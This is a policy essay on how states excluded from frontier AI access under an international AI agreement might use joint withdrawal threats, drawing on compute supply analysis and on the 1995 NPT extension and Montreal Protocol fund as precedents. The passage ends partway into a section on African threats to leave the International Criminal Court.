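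Open models also strengthen an exit threat less than one might expect, because a state can usually download them without leaving the agreement. Leaving makes them more useful to the state only if the agreement forbids its members to run or retrain models that others may use freely.

According to Xinhua, the UN's scientific panel on AI advised countries shortly before the Bridgetown summit that they could use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. The panel thought a country could make a useful language model at modest cost from an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It stressed that all of these options require investment in data, skills and institutions, and it considered the effect of frontier models on national productivity still uncertain. The panel was giving advice on development and did not discuss leaving agreements.

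If the panel is right, a country could leave an agreement and still get much of what it wants from AI. But it would also have lost less by waiting, so the incumbents' broken promise would matter less to it. The numerical example used earlier to test whether a threat is credible can show both effects. In that example, a waiting member gets 10 a year and access would add 8. If the chance of receiving access is 10% each year, the member gains by leaving only if being outside the agreement is worth more than 16.2.

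Now suppose that open models are worth 4 a year to the state inside or outside the agreement, and that frontier access would add only 4 more. A state that got 13 outside now gets 17, while the amount it needs there to make a credible threat rises to 18.1. Its shortfall drops from 3.2 to 1.1 because it would give up less by abandoning hope of access. But each year without access now deprives it of only 4, half as much as before.

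### Chips from a rival, a landlord or a home-built site

A country that downloads a model still needs computing power to run it, and far more to train a frontier model of its own. If China stayed outside the agreement, or quietly helped states that left, it would be the obvious supplier. It already offers developing countries cheap or free models, but chips would be much harder for it to spare.

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two gaps and projects that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of fast memory chips is limiting Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

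China also needs more chips than it can make, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that the shortage will get worse. The paper argues that large American chip sales to China could ease the shortage and help China build data centres around the world. The United States therefore has some control over how much its main rival could offer a departing state.

The Horinger site is one of the largest in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A training run that occupied Colossus 2 for 100 days would take nearly four years at Horinger, if both used their chips equally well. A departing state that copied China's best sites would still be far behind the frontier.

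It would also have to pay for them. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's working buildings cost about $6.4 billion, and their computers draw 170 megawatts. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Few countries could match that spending. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) says many developing countries are already heavily in debt and have little money for costly AI industrial policies. It adds that they could still benefit from adopting AI.

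A state that only wants to run and adapt open models could manage with much less. At Horinger's average, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would cost about $79 million, including the buildings. That much computing capacity would be enough for some public services and research, but hardly for a whole economy.

Renting computing power is cheaper at first but far less secure. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A country that left an agreement because an incumbent state withheld access might therefore end up renting from companies based in that same state.

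China has shown that a country can get a lot of computing power by renting it abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that Chinese users would get remote access to foreign computing power equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A month later, Washington announced its rule against using rented machines to get around chip controls. A small country would have fewer providers to choose from and less money to pay them.

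### Three kinds of state

Suppose three excluded states have each waited two years for a promised model. The first has large data centres and plenty of capital. The second has skilled developers but few chips, and the third has neither. The table assumes that each state would leave the agreement on its own.

| State | What it could obtain outside | What the incumbents would lose | Force of its exit threat |
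|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres and capital | Open models, hired experts, and its existing chips for a few years | Limits on large clusters, and perhaps a site for developers avoiding the rules | Strong, if the state controls its chips |
| Skilled developers, few chips | Adapted open models and some rented computing power | Control over research, if the agreement covers it | Moderate under a strict agreement, otherwise weak |
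| Neither | Open models, mostly as other people built them | One signature, and perhaps chip records | Weak, unless many chips pass through the country |

The first state's strength depends on who controls its data centres. If an American cloud company owns most of them, the US government could order the company to stop serving local customers. The state could seize the chips, but it would then need people who could run them without the owner's help, and the seizure would scare off other foreign investors.

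If the state does own its chips, it has a strong position for a few years. It can use them for whatever it likes from the day its withdrawal takes effect, and it can pay foreign engineers to come. But the chips will age and the incumbents can refuse to replace them, so the state does best to make its threat while the chips are new. It may also mind the delay least, since it can already run good open models on a large scale.

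The rules on research matter most for the second state. If the agreement limits only computing power, the incumbents can let the state leave and deny it chips. If it also restricts research on training methods, the state's departure worries them more, because a small team can do some of that research with modest equipment and is hard to monitor from outside.

There are enough such researchers for this to matter. A Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 people who published at a leading AI conference in 2025 found that three-quarters worked for employers in the United States or China and the rest worked elsewhere, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Some of the countries outside the United States and China where these researchers work can also train models from scratch. In Switzerland, a public consortium has built a national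 model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla.

A government that quits the agreement to give its AI industry more freedom may lose its best researchers to a foreign laboratory with a large supply of chips. The incumbents could encourage this by offering the researchers visas, which would bring in skilled staff and weaken the state's threat to withdraw.

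The third state usually has little to bargain with, even though it may need the promised model most. Outside the agreement, it could follow the UN panel's advice and adapt an open model, but it could have done that as a member. The incumbents would lose a signatory and save the cost of serving it. The state has more leverage if it has a busy port or an airport that many chips pass through. It can then do real harm without any AI industry, although it could also face sanctions.

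### When enforcement follows a state out

All of this assumes that a state can do as it likes once it leaves, which Scher and colleagues would dispute. Under their draft, the coalition would continue enforcement against a state that left, imposing sanctions and denying it AI chips and the equipment to make them. They believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work, if its members were worried enough.

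This objection is convincing when only one state threatens to leave. It means the state would get less by leaving, and it limits what the incumbents could lose. If they can prevent a departing state from building anything dangerous at a cost of E, they lose roughly E plus any harm they fail to prevent, however terrible the forbidden system might have been. For a state with no large data centres, E may be close to zero, because refusing to sell it chips is enough.

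How hard it is to enforce an agreement against thirty states depends on the method. As long as a few companies make all the best chips, export controls are not much harder to enforce against many states than against a few, apart from the lost sales. Sanctions become harder to sustain as the number of targets grows, because the incumbents give up trade with each country they punish, while the punished countries can trade with each other.

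The incumbents are also more likely to miss a secret project if more states start one. Suppose they have a 95% chance of discovering and stopping any one project in time. If five states each start a project, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project. With thirty projects it would be 79%, but most of the thirty states would have neither the chips nor the wish to try, so five is a more realistic figure for a large walkout.

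Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite export controls, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. China is a far larger customer than any state likely to leave over withheld access, and most of this demand would disappear if China helped enforce the agreement. But states that left together would have little reason to police the trade for the incumbents, and some might profit from it.

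Restrictions on many countries at once can also create customers for a rival. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, warned that the rule could lead to an alternative set of AI technology led in practice by China. The paper listed Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose plans depended on more computing power. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, so the warning was never tested. China's shortage of chips suggests that a shift to Chinese technology would have been slow.

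The warning applies less to an agreement that China helps to lead, because the states that left would have no large rival to turn to. But even the United States and China would need other governments to search cargoes, freeze bank accounts and turn away business, which would often hurt those governments too. Governments still waiting for their own models would be reluctant to do this to thirty states that had left over the same grievance.

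## How a joint threat is held together or broken up

When many states leave an agreement together, the agreement becomes harder to enforce, and each state has better prospects outside it than if it had left alone. Twenty countries could split the cost of a data centre like Huawei's $6.4 billion site at Horinger for $320 million each, if somebody sold them the chips. They could also share engineers, and a supplier that would ignore one small customer might negotiate with a bloc.

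Penalties also get weaker as more countries leave. If the incumbents will give up 60 a year in trade to punish departures, they can use all 60 against one country but only 3 against each of twenty. Leaving together also looks less like the act of a rogue state. If twenty governments with clean inspection records left on the same day for the same stated reason, outsiders would pay more attention to that reason. In the earlier test of whether one state's threat is credible, each extra state that joins the threat makes being outside more valuable and reduces the losses from leaving.

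### Why members hold back

If a joint threat works, the incumbents will probably open access to every excluded state, including those that did not join it. Each government would therefore like the others to make the threat while it stays on good terms with the suppliers. If enough governments think this way, nobody makes the threat.

Even a government that wants to take part has a reason to wait. Leaving with ten others may benefit it, but leaving with only two may do it severe harm, so it wants to see the others' withdrawal notices before it files its own. They can all end up waiting even though they would all gain by leaving together. To avoid this, each government could sign a conditional notice that takes effect only when enough others have signed one. They could also file ordinary notices together and revoke them before they take effect if too few states follow.

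Neither device stops the incumbents from paying members to stay, and this is usually the harder problem.

### What it costs to break up a group

Suppose states benefit from leaving only if at least 11 of them leave. Giving all the excluded states access would cost the incumbents 100, and a walkout would cost them more. The incumbents can also offer one member a side deal, such as a loan or a hosted model ahead of everyone else, which would cost them 6. These figures are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

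The incumbents have to reduce a group of n states to 10 to break it up. That takes n − 10 side deals and costs 6(n − 10). The last ten states get nothing, because they no longer gain by leaving.

| Members | Side deals needed | Cost of the deals | Cheaper for the incumbents | Chance that at least 11 leave if each member is 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 12 | Side deals | 2% |
| 20 | 10 | 60 | Side deals | 76% |
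| 27 | 17 | 102 | Access for all | 99% |

A group of 12 is big enough to leave, but the incumbents can stop it for about an eighth of what access would cost. Keeping the promise becomes cheaper than stopping the group only when it reaches 27 members. Eleven members would gain by leaving even without the other 16, but the threat works only if those 16 are included.

Surplus members also protect the group against governments that back out without being paid to. The last column assumes that each member has a 60% chance of carrying out the threat, independently of the others. In practice, governments watch each other, so a few early desertions could cause even a large group to collapse.

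The price of a side deal depends on how confident members are that the threat will succeed. Suppose access is worth 8 to a member, and accepting a deal means giving up its claim to access. If it thinks the threat has a 75% chance of success, it will want at least 6. If its confidence drops to 25%, it will settle for 2, and the incumbents can break up the group of 27 for 34. A rumour that others have already settled could therefore save the incumbents a lot of money by lowering members' confidence.

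States will settle for even less in return for deserting if they can still share in whatever the others win. Each of the 27 can then assume that the other 26 will succeed without it, so it can accept almost any offer. The group can guard against this by demanding access only for states that maintain the threat to the end. That would also give quiet governments a reason to join.

Secret offers help the incumbents because members have to guess how many of their partners are still committed. A government that has settled can keep attending the group's meetings until the planned withdrawal and then not leave. Secrecy about who belongs to the group hurts the incumbents, who may waste money on states that never meant to leave. But it also keeps members from knowing how many they are, and they need a reliable count before they will risk leaving.

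Real groups also have unequal members. Suppose the 27 include two rich partners with chips of their own, and the group needs at least one of them to carry out its threat. The incumbents can then break up the threat by paying those two 20 each and ignoring the other 25. A third rich partner would raise the total from 40 to 60, but ten more poor ones would not change it. A member may also matter because others follow its lead, as South Africa's part in the 1995 decision on the NPT shows.

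### A treaty that needed renewing

The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted the NPT to be permanent. Switzerland, Italy and others refused to bind themselves permanently without firmer guarantees of disarmament. The compromise was Article X.2, which required a conference twenty-five years after the treaty took effect to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". An American arms control official told ADST, which collects diplomats' oral histories, that the parties could have extended the treaty by a single day.

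States without nuclear weapons could therefore threaten not to renew the treaty, which was easier than threatening to leave it. A lapse would free every state at once, so none had to fear leaving alone, give notice or cite extraordinary events. But the threat still needed enough states behind it to keep supporters of indefinite extension from reaching the 90 votes they needed.

It was also unclear what would happen if no side won a majority. Some analysts thought a deadlock would cast doubt on whether the treaty was still in force. Thomas Graham, who later led the American campaign for extension, had argued in 1989 that the treaty would continue. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) point out in *A subtle call to greatness* that, if Graham was right, the opponents would have annoyed the United States for nothing.

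Much of the opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, its members feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons indefinitely without being held accountable. Non-aligned states had already prevented agreement at the 1990 review conference because its closing text did not press hard enough for a ban on nuclear tests.

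In 1995, however, the opponents had several competing plans.

| Proposal | Who favoured it | When the treaty could next have ended |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | United States, Russia and their allies | No date |
| Five years only | Venezuela | 2000 |
| One fixed period | Nigeria | At the end of the period |
| Rolling periods of 25 years | Indonesia | 2020 |
| Rolling periods, each needing a new vote | South African diplomats, in private | 2010, with the 15-year periods they had in mind |

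Each plan would have left the opponents with a different amount of leverage. A single fixed period was the most drastic because, according to a South African legal opinion, it would have ended the treaty automatically. With rolling periods, the treaty could either continue unless a majority voted to stop it, or stop unless a majority voted to continue it. The South African diplomats wanted the second version, under which the nuclear powers would have had to win a majority every time.

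The non-aligned states never agreed on any of these. They did not even adopt a common position against indefinite extension, because South Africa and Benin blocked it. Onderco and Van Wyk (2019), in *Birth of a norm champion*, add that France had persuaded Benin.

### How the United States found its majority

Only 84 of the treaty's 140 parties had attended the 1990 conference. Since Article X.2 required a majority of all parties, every absent state would in effect count against extension. The Americans therefore proposed moving the 1995 conference from Geneva to New York, where more small countries have diplomatic missions. They also encouraged new states to join, including several tiny ones in the South Pacific. The US Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, paid for a representative of Palau to fly in. In the end 174 states took part.

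The Americans and their allies negotiated with the non-aligned states one by one. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, described looking for the leading opponents and countries that might change sides, then trying to isolate the critics. President Clinton sent "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico, according to The New York Times. Just before the conference, his secretary of state mentioned that American aid had recently saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Other governments heard hints about nuclear cooperation and trade. When Venezuela gave up its opposition, its ambassador resigned in protest and blamed outside pressure.

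None of this proves that any government sold its vote. Westdal called talk of a massive power play simplistic and wrong. Craig and colleagues, who collected these examples, reply that a close American ally would hardly have felt the pressure itself. A hint that a country might lose something can work in much the same way as a side deal, but the incumbent has to give up nothing if the hint succeeds.

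The West also had reason to worry about desertions. *The NPT Extension Conference* (NonPro Archive, 2023), a pre-conference assessment, warned that the West had to stop its non-aligned supporters from defecting and secure favourable voting rules. Early American and Canadian surveys found about 80 states in favour of indefinite extension and another 15 or 16 leaning towards it, according to the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute.

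German diplomats were less optimistic at first. In January 1995, their ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva expected only 50 to 60 certain votes, with another 25 to 35 states leaning that way. By 6 April, the German foreign ministry counted 101 firm supporters and 12 leaning. Onderco and Van Wyk found both estimates in the ministry's archive, though the two are not strictly comparable. If the later one was right, the opponents had lost before the conference opened on 17 April.

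### South Africa changes its mind

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. After it elected Nelson Mandela in 1994, few countries had more authority with both sides. South Africa's diplomats expected most states to want five-year extensions and the United States to reject anything under 25 years, so they planned to offer 15-year extensions as a compromise.

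South Africa's diplomats kept this plan quiet. A memorandum from February 1995, described in the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, advised against revealing it too early, so that South Africa could mediate later. When they talked to foreign colleagues, the diplomats favoured "perpetual" extension, which the Americans and Canadians could easily mistake for indefinite extension. South Africa floated a 25-year rolling extension at a preparatory meeting but didn't win over many non-aligned states, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. It never openly campaigned for the version its diplomats preferred, so other governments had little chance to organise around it.

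Meanwhile the Americans bypassed the diplomats and appealed directly to South Africa's leaders. Clinton and Colin Powell, the former head of the US armed forces, wrote to Mandela. Vice President Al Gore wrote to Mandela's deputy, Thabo Mbeki, and Clinton lobbied Mbeki in person during Mbeki's visit to Washington. At the end of March, South Africa's foreign minister still said he preferred a limited extension. On 1 April officials met near Pretoria to consider eight options, and Mbeki chose indefinite extension.

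Mbeki also suggested a set of principles for judging how well the treaty was working. The meeting decided that South Africa's support would not depend on them, and it made that decision before the country knew what it wanted in return. Two diplomats then had 24 hours to write a first draft of the principles. One of them, Peter Goosen, remembered sitting in the office wondering, "what are we going to ask for?"

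Historians disagree about the reason. Craig and colleagues emphasise the new government's need for American investment. Onderco and Van Wyk think that pressure cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States had lobbied seventy other countries. They note that Mbeki described arms control as part of South Africa's commitment to human rights, and that holding out against a likely majority would have hurt the country's standing. They could not find minutes of the meeting or interview Mbeki, so their account of his motives is partly guesswork.

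The United States could probably have won without South Africa's vote, but the switch gave other non-aligned states a respectable way to agree. In interviews published by Welsh (1995), one participant ranked South Africa's "very imaginative" proposal as the second most important factor in the outcome.

### What the opponents received

The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, sounded out the delegations and found a majority for indefinite extension. He wanted an agreement without a vote, because a narrow majority would have permanently bound dozens of states to something they had opposed. Opponents could therefore still ask for something in return for not objecting, but much less than they could have asked for their votes if the Americans had been short of a majority.

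On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely by consensus, as part of a package:

- A statement of principles called for a treaty banning nuclear tests no later than 1996 and a ban on making fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon. It also promised "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals.
- Stronger reviews meant more preparatory meetings before each five-yearly conference, and a clearer mandate to recommend future steps. The conferences gained no power to make anyone follow the recommendations.
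- A resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Egypt negotiated it largely between themselves, and it was aimed mainly at Israel, which was not a party to the NPT.

The Middle East resolution was put together in a hurry. According to the official United Nations record (1995), Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored the final draft, delegates received it in English that morning, and the conference waived its rule requiring 24 hours' notice.

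The extension was the only legally binding part of the package. Pretorius and Sauer report Dhanapala's later argument that it was indefinite but conditional on the other promises. But the conference did not specify what would happen if the nuclear powers broke those promises. According to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), many governments had wanted to link the review of the treaty's performance to the decision on its future, but the two discussions ran largely separately.

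### What became of the promises

Governments finished negotiating the test ban treaty in 1996, meeting that deadline. But the treaty has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. There is still no treaty on fissile material and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East. Governments made more promises at later review conferences, but eventually stopped.

| Review conference | Agreed final document? | What it promised, or what prevented agreement |
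|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | 13 steps on arms control and disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Disputes over the agenda and earlier promises |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | The United States opposed a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station |
| 2026 | No | Iran and the United States disagreed about how to describe Iran's nuclear programme |

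Pretorius and Sauer count the 2000 and 2010 plans among the promises that were never carried out. The nuclear powers sometimes questioned what they had agreed to and sometimes said they needed more time. Excluded states waiting for an AI model might hear similar answers.

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks of talks in New York. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft to the delegates because he could see they did not agree. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

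Broken disarmament promises do not fully explain these failures. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the last three conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Only the 2015 dispute was directly about the 1995 package. Before 1995, states without nuclear weapons held up agreement to get faster disarmament, whereas the United States in 2015 and Russia in 2022 did so to protect their own interests. A failed conference no longer puts the treaty's renewal at risk, so a nuclear power has less to lose by blocking one.

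Viet called the third failure in a row disastrous. Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to РИА Новости. By October, the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) was warning that the review process was becoming irrelevant. Divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology remained in late November, as Khotcholava (2026) pointed out in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

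### Did the opponents throw their leverage away?

Miguel Marín-Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who led the non-aligned campaign for disarmament, thought the world had "squandered a unique opportunity". Craig and colleagues agree, and argue that states without nuclear weapons gave up their only leverage over the nuclear powers in return for a face-saving package. According to a Washington Post analysis at the time, the United States had given up "surprisingly little".

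Later events give this argument some support. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers stayed away from the talks, and the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never sign. States without nuclear weapons could still act together in large numbers, but the nuclear powers no longer needed their votes to keep the NPT in force.

The case for indefinite extension starts from these states' own interest in the NPT, which made their neighbours less likely to build nuclear weapons. Even the South African memorandum that recommended rolling extension warned that failing to extend the treaty indefinitely would harm the country's security. These states were partly threatening to hurt themselves when they threatened to let the treaty lapse, and the Americans could see that.

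Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete (2026), in *Outcome Pending Negotiations*, defend the treaty on similar grounds. They argue that people should judge it by whether it limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and that a conference without a final document is not necessarily a failure. NATO funded their paper, and they direct most of their criticism at Russia and China, but even the treaty's critics accept part of their argument. Craig and colleagues write that, as far as anyone knows, no new state has begun a nuclear weapons programme since the Cold War ended. They give much of the credit to American power, so it is hard to say how much the permanent extension contributed.

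The treaty has other benefits, including inspections and help with nuclear medicine, but they have not reached everyone who was promised them. Chatham House's *Why a stalling NPT is a wake-up call for global security* (2023) notes that many countries in the Global South still lack radiological cancer treatment.

Rolling extension would also have risked losing the treaty. If each renewal vote had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing the treaty over four votes in sixty years would be 19%. A state that mainly feared its neighbours might reasonably have refused to accept that risk for faster disarmament.

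Still, the opponents had an alternative to both a permanent treaty and no treaty. A 25-year rolling extension would have kept the NPT in force and given them another vote in 2020, when they could have judged the nuclear powers on their record, though the same lobbying could have divided them again. The main weakness of the 1995 bargain was that the extension was permanent and binding immediately, while everything offered in return depended on the nuclear powers' later goodwill.

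Excluded states in an AI agreement would face a similar dilemma, because many would want protection from dangerous AI as well as access to frontier models. They might have more room to bargain if the United States and China were incumbents competing for their support. Craig and colleagues emphasise that the non-aligned states had no second superpower to turn to in 1995.

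## Two joint threats compared: the ozone fund and the International Criminal Court

In 1990, China and India helped win a fund for developing countries by refusing to join an agreement to protect the ozone layer. African governments later threatened to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) and got little more than a change to its rules on which defendants must attend their trials. Both groups complained that powerful countries had written the rules to suit themselves, but China and India could harm those countries much more by refusing to cooperate.

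### What the ozone treaty first offered

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Developing countries that used little could wait another ten years and increase their use in the meantime.

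The treaty also called for subsidies and shared technology, without specifying how much any country would get. Many developing countries saw this as little more than a promise (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Among the developing countries that were main CFC users, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined by the time talks on new terms began in 1989 (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*).

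China and India stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to solve it. In 1987 rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs. In 1989 China proposed a fund that industrialised countries would finance in full, and it wanted the more expensive substitutes free of charge. India worried more about dependence. It expected foreign companies to control the substitutes, some of which would themselves need replacing within decades, so it asked for the technology to make them itself.

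### Why the rich countries paid

China and India used only a small share of the world's CFCs in the late 1980s, but they had just built up their own CFC industries. Pfluger counts twelve CFC factories in China and four in India by 1989. DeSombre cites a forecast from the time that the two countries would account for a third of world consumption by 2008. The members could therefore have given up CFCs at great expense and still lost much of the ozone layer.

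A Chinese official admitted that ozone loss would hurt China most because it had the most people, but said the country was so eager to modernise that it would keep making the chemicals. The non-aligned states would also have hurt themselves by carrying out their threat in 1995, but China's threat was easier to believe because CFCs were cheap and useful, and it was already making them.

The members had tried to make staying out expensive. They banned CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993, and planned to ban imports of products containing CFCs. DeSombre thinks these bans gave countries that could not make CFCs a good reason to join, but would not have been enough for China and India, which could have supplied each other and formed their own trading bloc. Pfluger thinks the bans mattered more, especially for India. India joined about six months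 before the export ban took effect, which fits Pfluger's view, although it had also waited two years after winning most of what it wanted.

The United States at first opposed a fund because it feared having to pay for every later environmental treaty as well. To prevent this, the final text states that the fund does not affect future arrangements on other environmental issues. The fear was still reasonable, since DeSombre found that all the major global environmental agreements since then have promised developing countries similar aid.

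### The London bargain

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members set up a three-year interim fund of $160 million, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) does not name the countries that would trigger the increase, but the head of the UN Environment Programme told the meeting that two of the countries still outside had over a third of the world's people. Britain likewise offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

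After the members adopted the new terms, India's representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the changes met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend the new text to their governments. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*). In June 1991 the members raised the fund to $200 million, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard's *HC Deb 27 June 1991 vol 193 c518W* (1991)), and the three-year total eventually reached $240 million.

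This was cheap for what the rich countries got. The United States, the largest contributor, owed a quarter of the original $160 million, or about $13 million a year. The fund has cost much more since then, with grants so far of $4.5 billion for 144 developing countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

The recipients also won a share of control. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* requires a balanced committee to run the fund, and the first had seven members from each side. If members cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others. Donors therefore cannot cut off a country, or recipients vote themselves more money, without support from the other group.

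The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of obeying the treaty, meaning costs a country would not otherwise have had. The members listed examples, including converting factories, buying patents and retraining workers. A government could add up such costs and request the total, which nobody could do with the NPT's vague promise of nuclear technology.

The promise of technology was weaker, because members must only take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes quickly and on fair terms. One developing country complained in London that rich governments could pass laws to stop exports of harmful technology but said they could not guarantee transfers of safe technology. Incumbents in an AI agreement could make the same excuse, since companies own most of the models.

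### How Article 5 deals with a shortfall

The London meeting also rewrote Article 5 so that developing countries had somewhere to go if the help did not arrive. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) gives the new text:

- Paragraph 5 states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations, and their carrying them out, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises of money and technology.
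- Paragraph 6 lets a developing country report that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet some or all of its limits because the help was inadequate. The members must consider the report at their next meeting and decide what to do.
- Paragraph 7 prevents anyone from starting the treaty's non-compliance procedure against that country before the meeting. The members can extend this protection.

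Suppose a country must stop using CFCs in refrigerators by the end of the year, but the fund has not paid to convert its only factory. The country can write to the treaty's secretariat and keep the factory open without facing proceedings. At the next meeting, the members might find the money, extend the deadline or decide that the country could have done more. They vote by the same double majority, so the donors alone cannot reject the complaint.

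Article 5 does not release the country from its limits. Paragraph 5 is about the country's capacity to comply, so a lawyer for the donors could argue that the duty itself remains. DeSombre points out that the Convention on Biological Diversity, adopted two years later, went further by making developing countries' performance of their obligations depend on the promised help. But even Article 5's weaker wording lets a country raise a broken promise without leaving the treaty or pretending to comply, which makes it an obvious model for an AI agreement.

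China and India also kept some bargaining power after they joined, because they received money years before they had to cut anything. Developing countries could lawfully expand CFC production until July 1999, when their first limit, a freeze, took effect. By the late 1990s China made 90% of the world's halons, a group of ozone-destroying gases used in fire extinguishers. In 1996 it asked the fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others, and the fund's committee eventually ruled out such payments. Developing countries pressed for more money in 1999, and Malaysia warned that it would delay its CFC phase-out until the fund grew.

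DeSombre wrote in 2000 that developing countries might still refuse to stop using CFCs, or might demand ever higher payments. They ended nearly all their CFC use by the 2010 deadline, although scientists later traced illegal emissions of one CFC to eastern China.

The fund's members have agreed to contribute less. They negotiate the total every three years, and settled on a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to Kaur's *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund*. Most of the new work concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the latest talks in Kigali. The members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición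 de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 28% less than the previous amount and little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. Article 5 also covers the HFC limits, so countries that cannot meet them may soon have reason to use paragraph 6.

### Refusing to join is different from leaving

China and India had not yet joined, so they were threatening to stay out rather than to leave. This probably made their position stronger. If the other side refuses its demand, a state that has threatened to leave must give notice, explain itself and lose the benefits of membership, whereas China and India only had to carry on as before. The earlier test of whether a threat is credible subtracts what a state would lose by leaving, which for them was nothing.

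Waiting also gave developing countries some leverage in the ozone negotiations, because each new factory increased the damage they could do to the ozone layer. They could see the terms, the committee and the first sums of money before they accepted any limits. Excluded states in an AI agreement would have neither advantage.

Holding out together was also easier because neither country had to choose a date or wonder whether the other would follow through. They could still have split, since China wanted to protect its exports and was keener to join, while India's government doubted that it could even find all the small businesses that used CFCs. A separate offer to China might have left India with much less bargaining power. The members instead opened the fund to every developing country that used only small amounts of CFCs. Pfluger calls this money a side payment, but it was not the kind of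 separate deal that breaks up a group.

A country that stays out has no promise to enforce, misses the benefits of membership while it waits, and has little influence if nobody minds its absence. Many small countries that made no CFCs could probably have stayed out for years without winning a fund, though they later drew on the one that China and India had helped to secure.

No country has left the Montreal Protocol since, according to Overheid.nl. Developing countries could not easily have left at first, because the withdrawal clause allows a party to give a year's notice only after four years under the first CFC limit. Most of them would have had to wait until 2003.

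### Africa's complaint against the court

The ICC opened in The Hague in 2002 and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. African governments helped create it, and at one time 34 of them were members, more than from any other region.

The African governments threatening to leave the court complained that it prosecuted selectively. By the end of 2015 it had opened nine investigations, all in Africa, while accusations against powerful countries elsewhere had led to no investigations. The UN Security Council had referred two of the nine, though three of its permanent members, the United States, Russia and China, did not belong to the court. The court's defenders replied that African governments had asked for five of the investigations, which many African victims also wanted.

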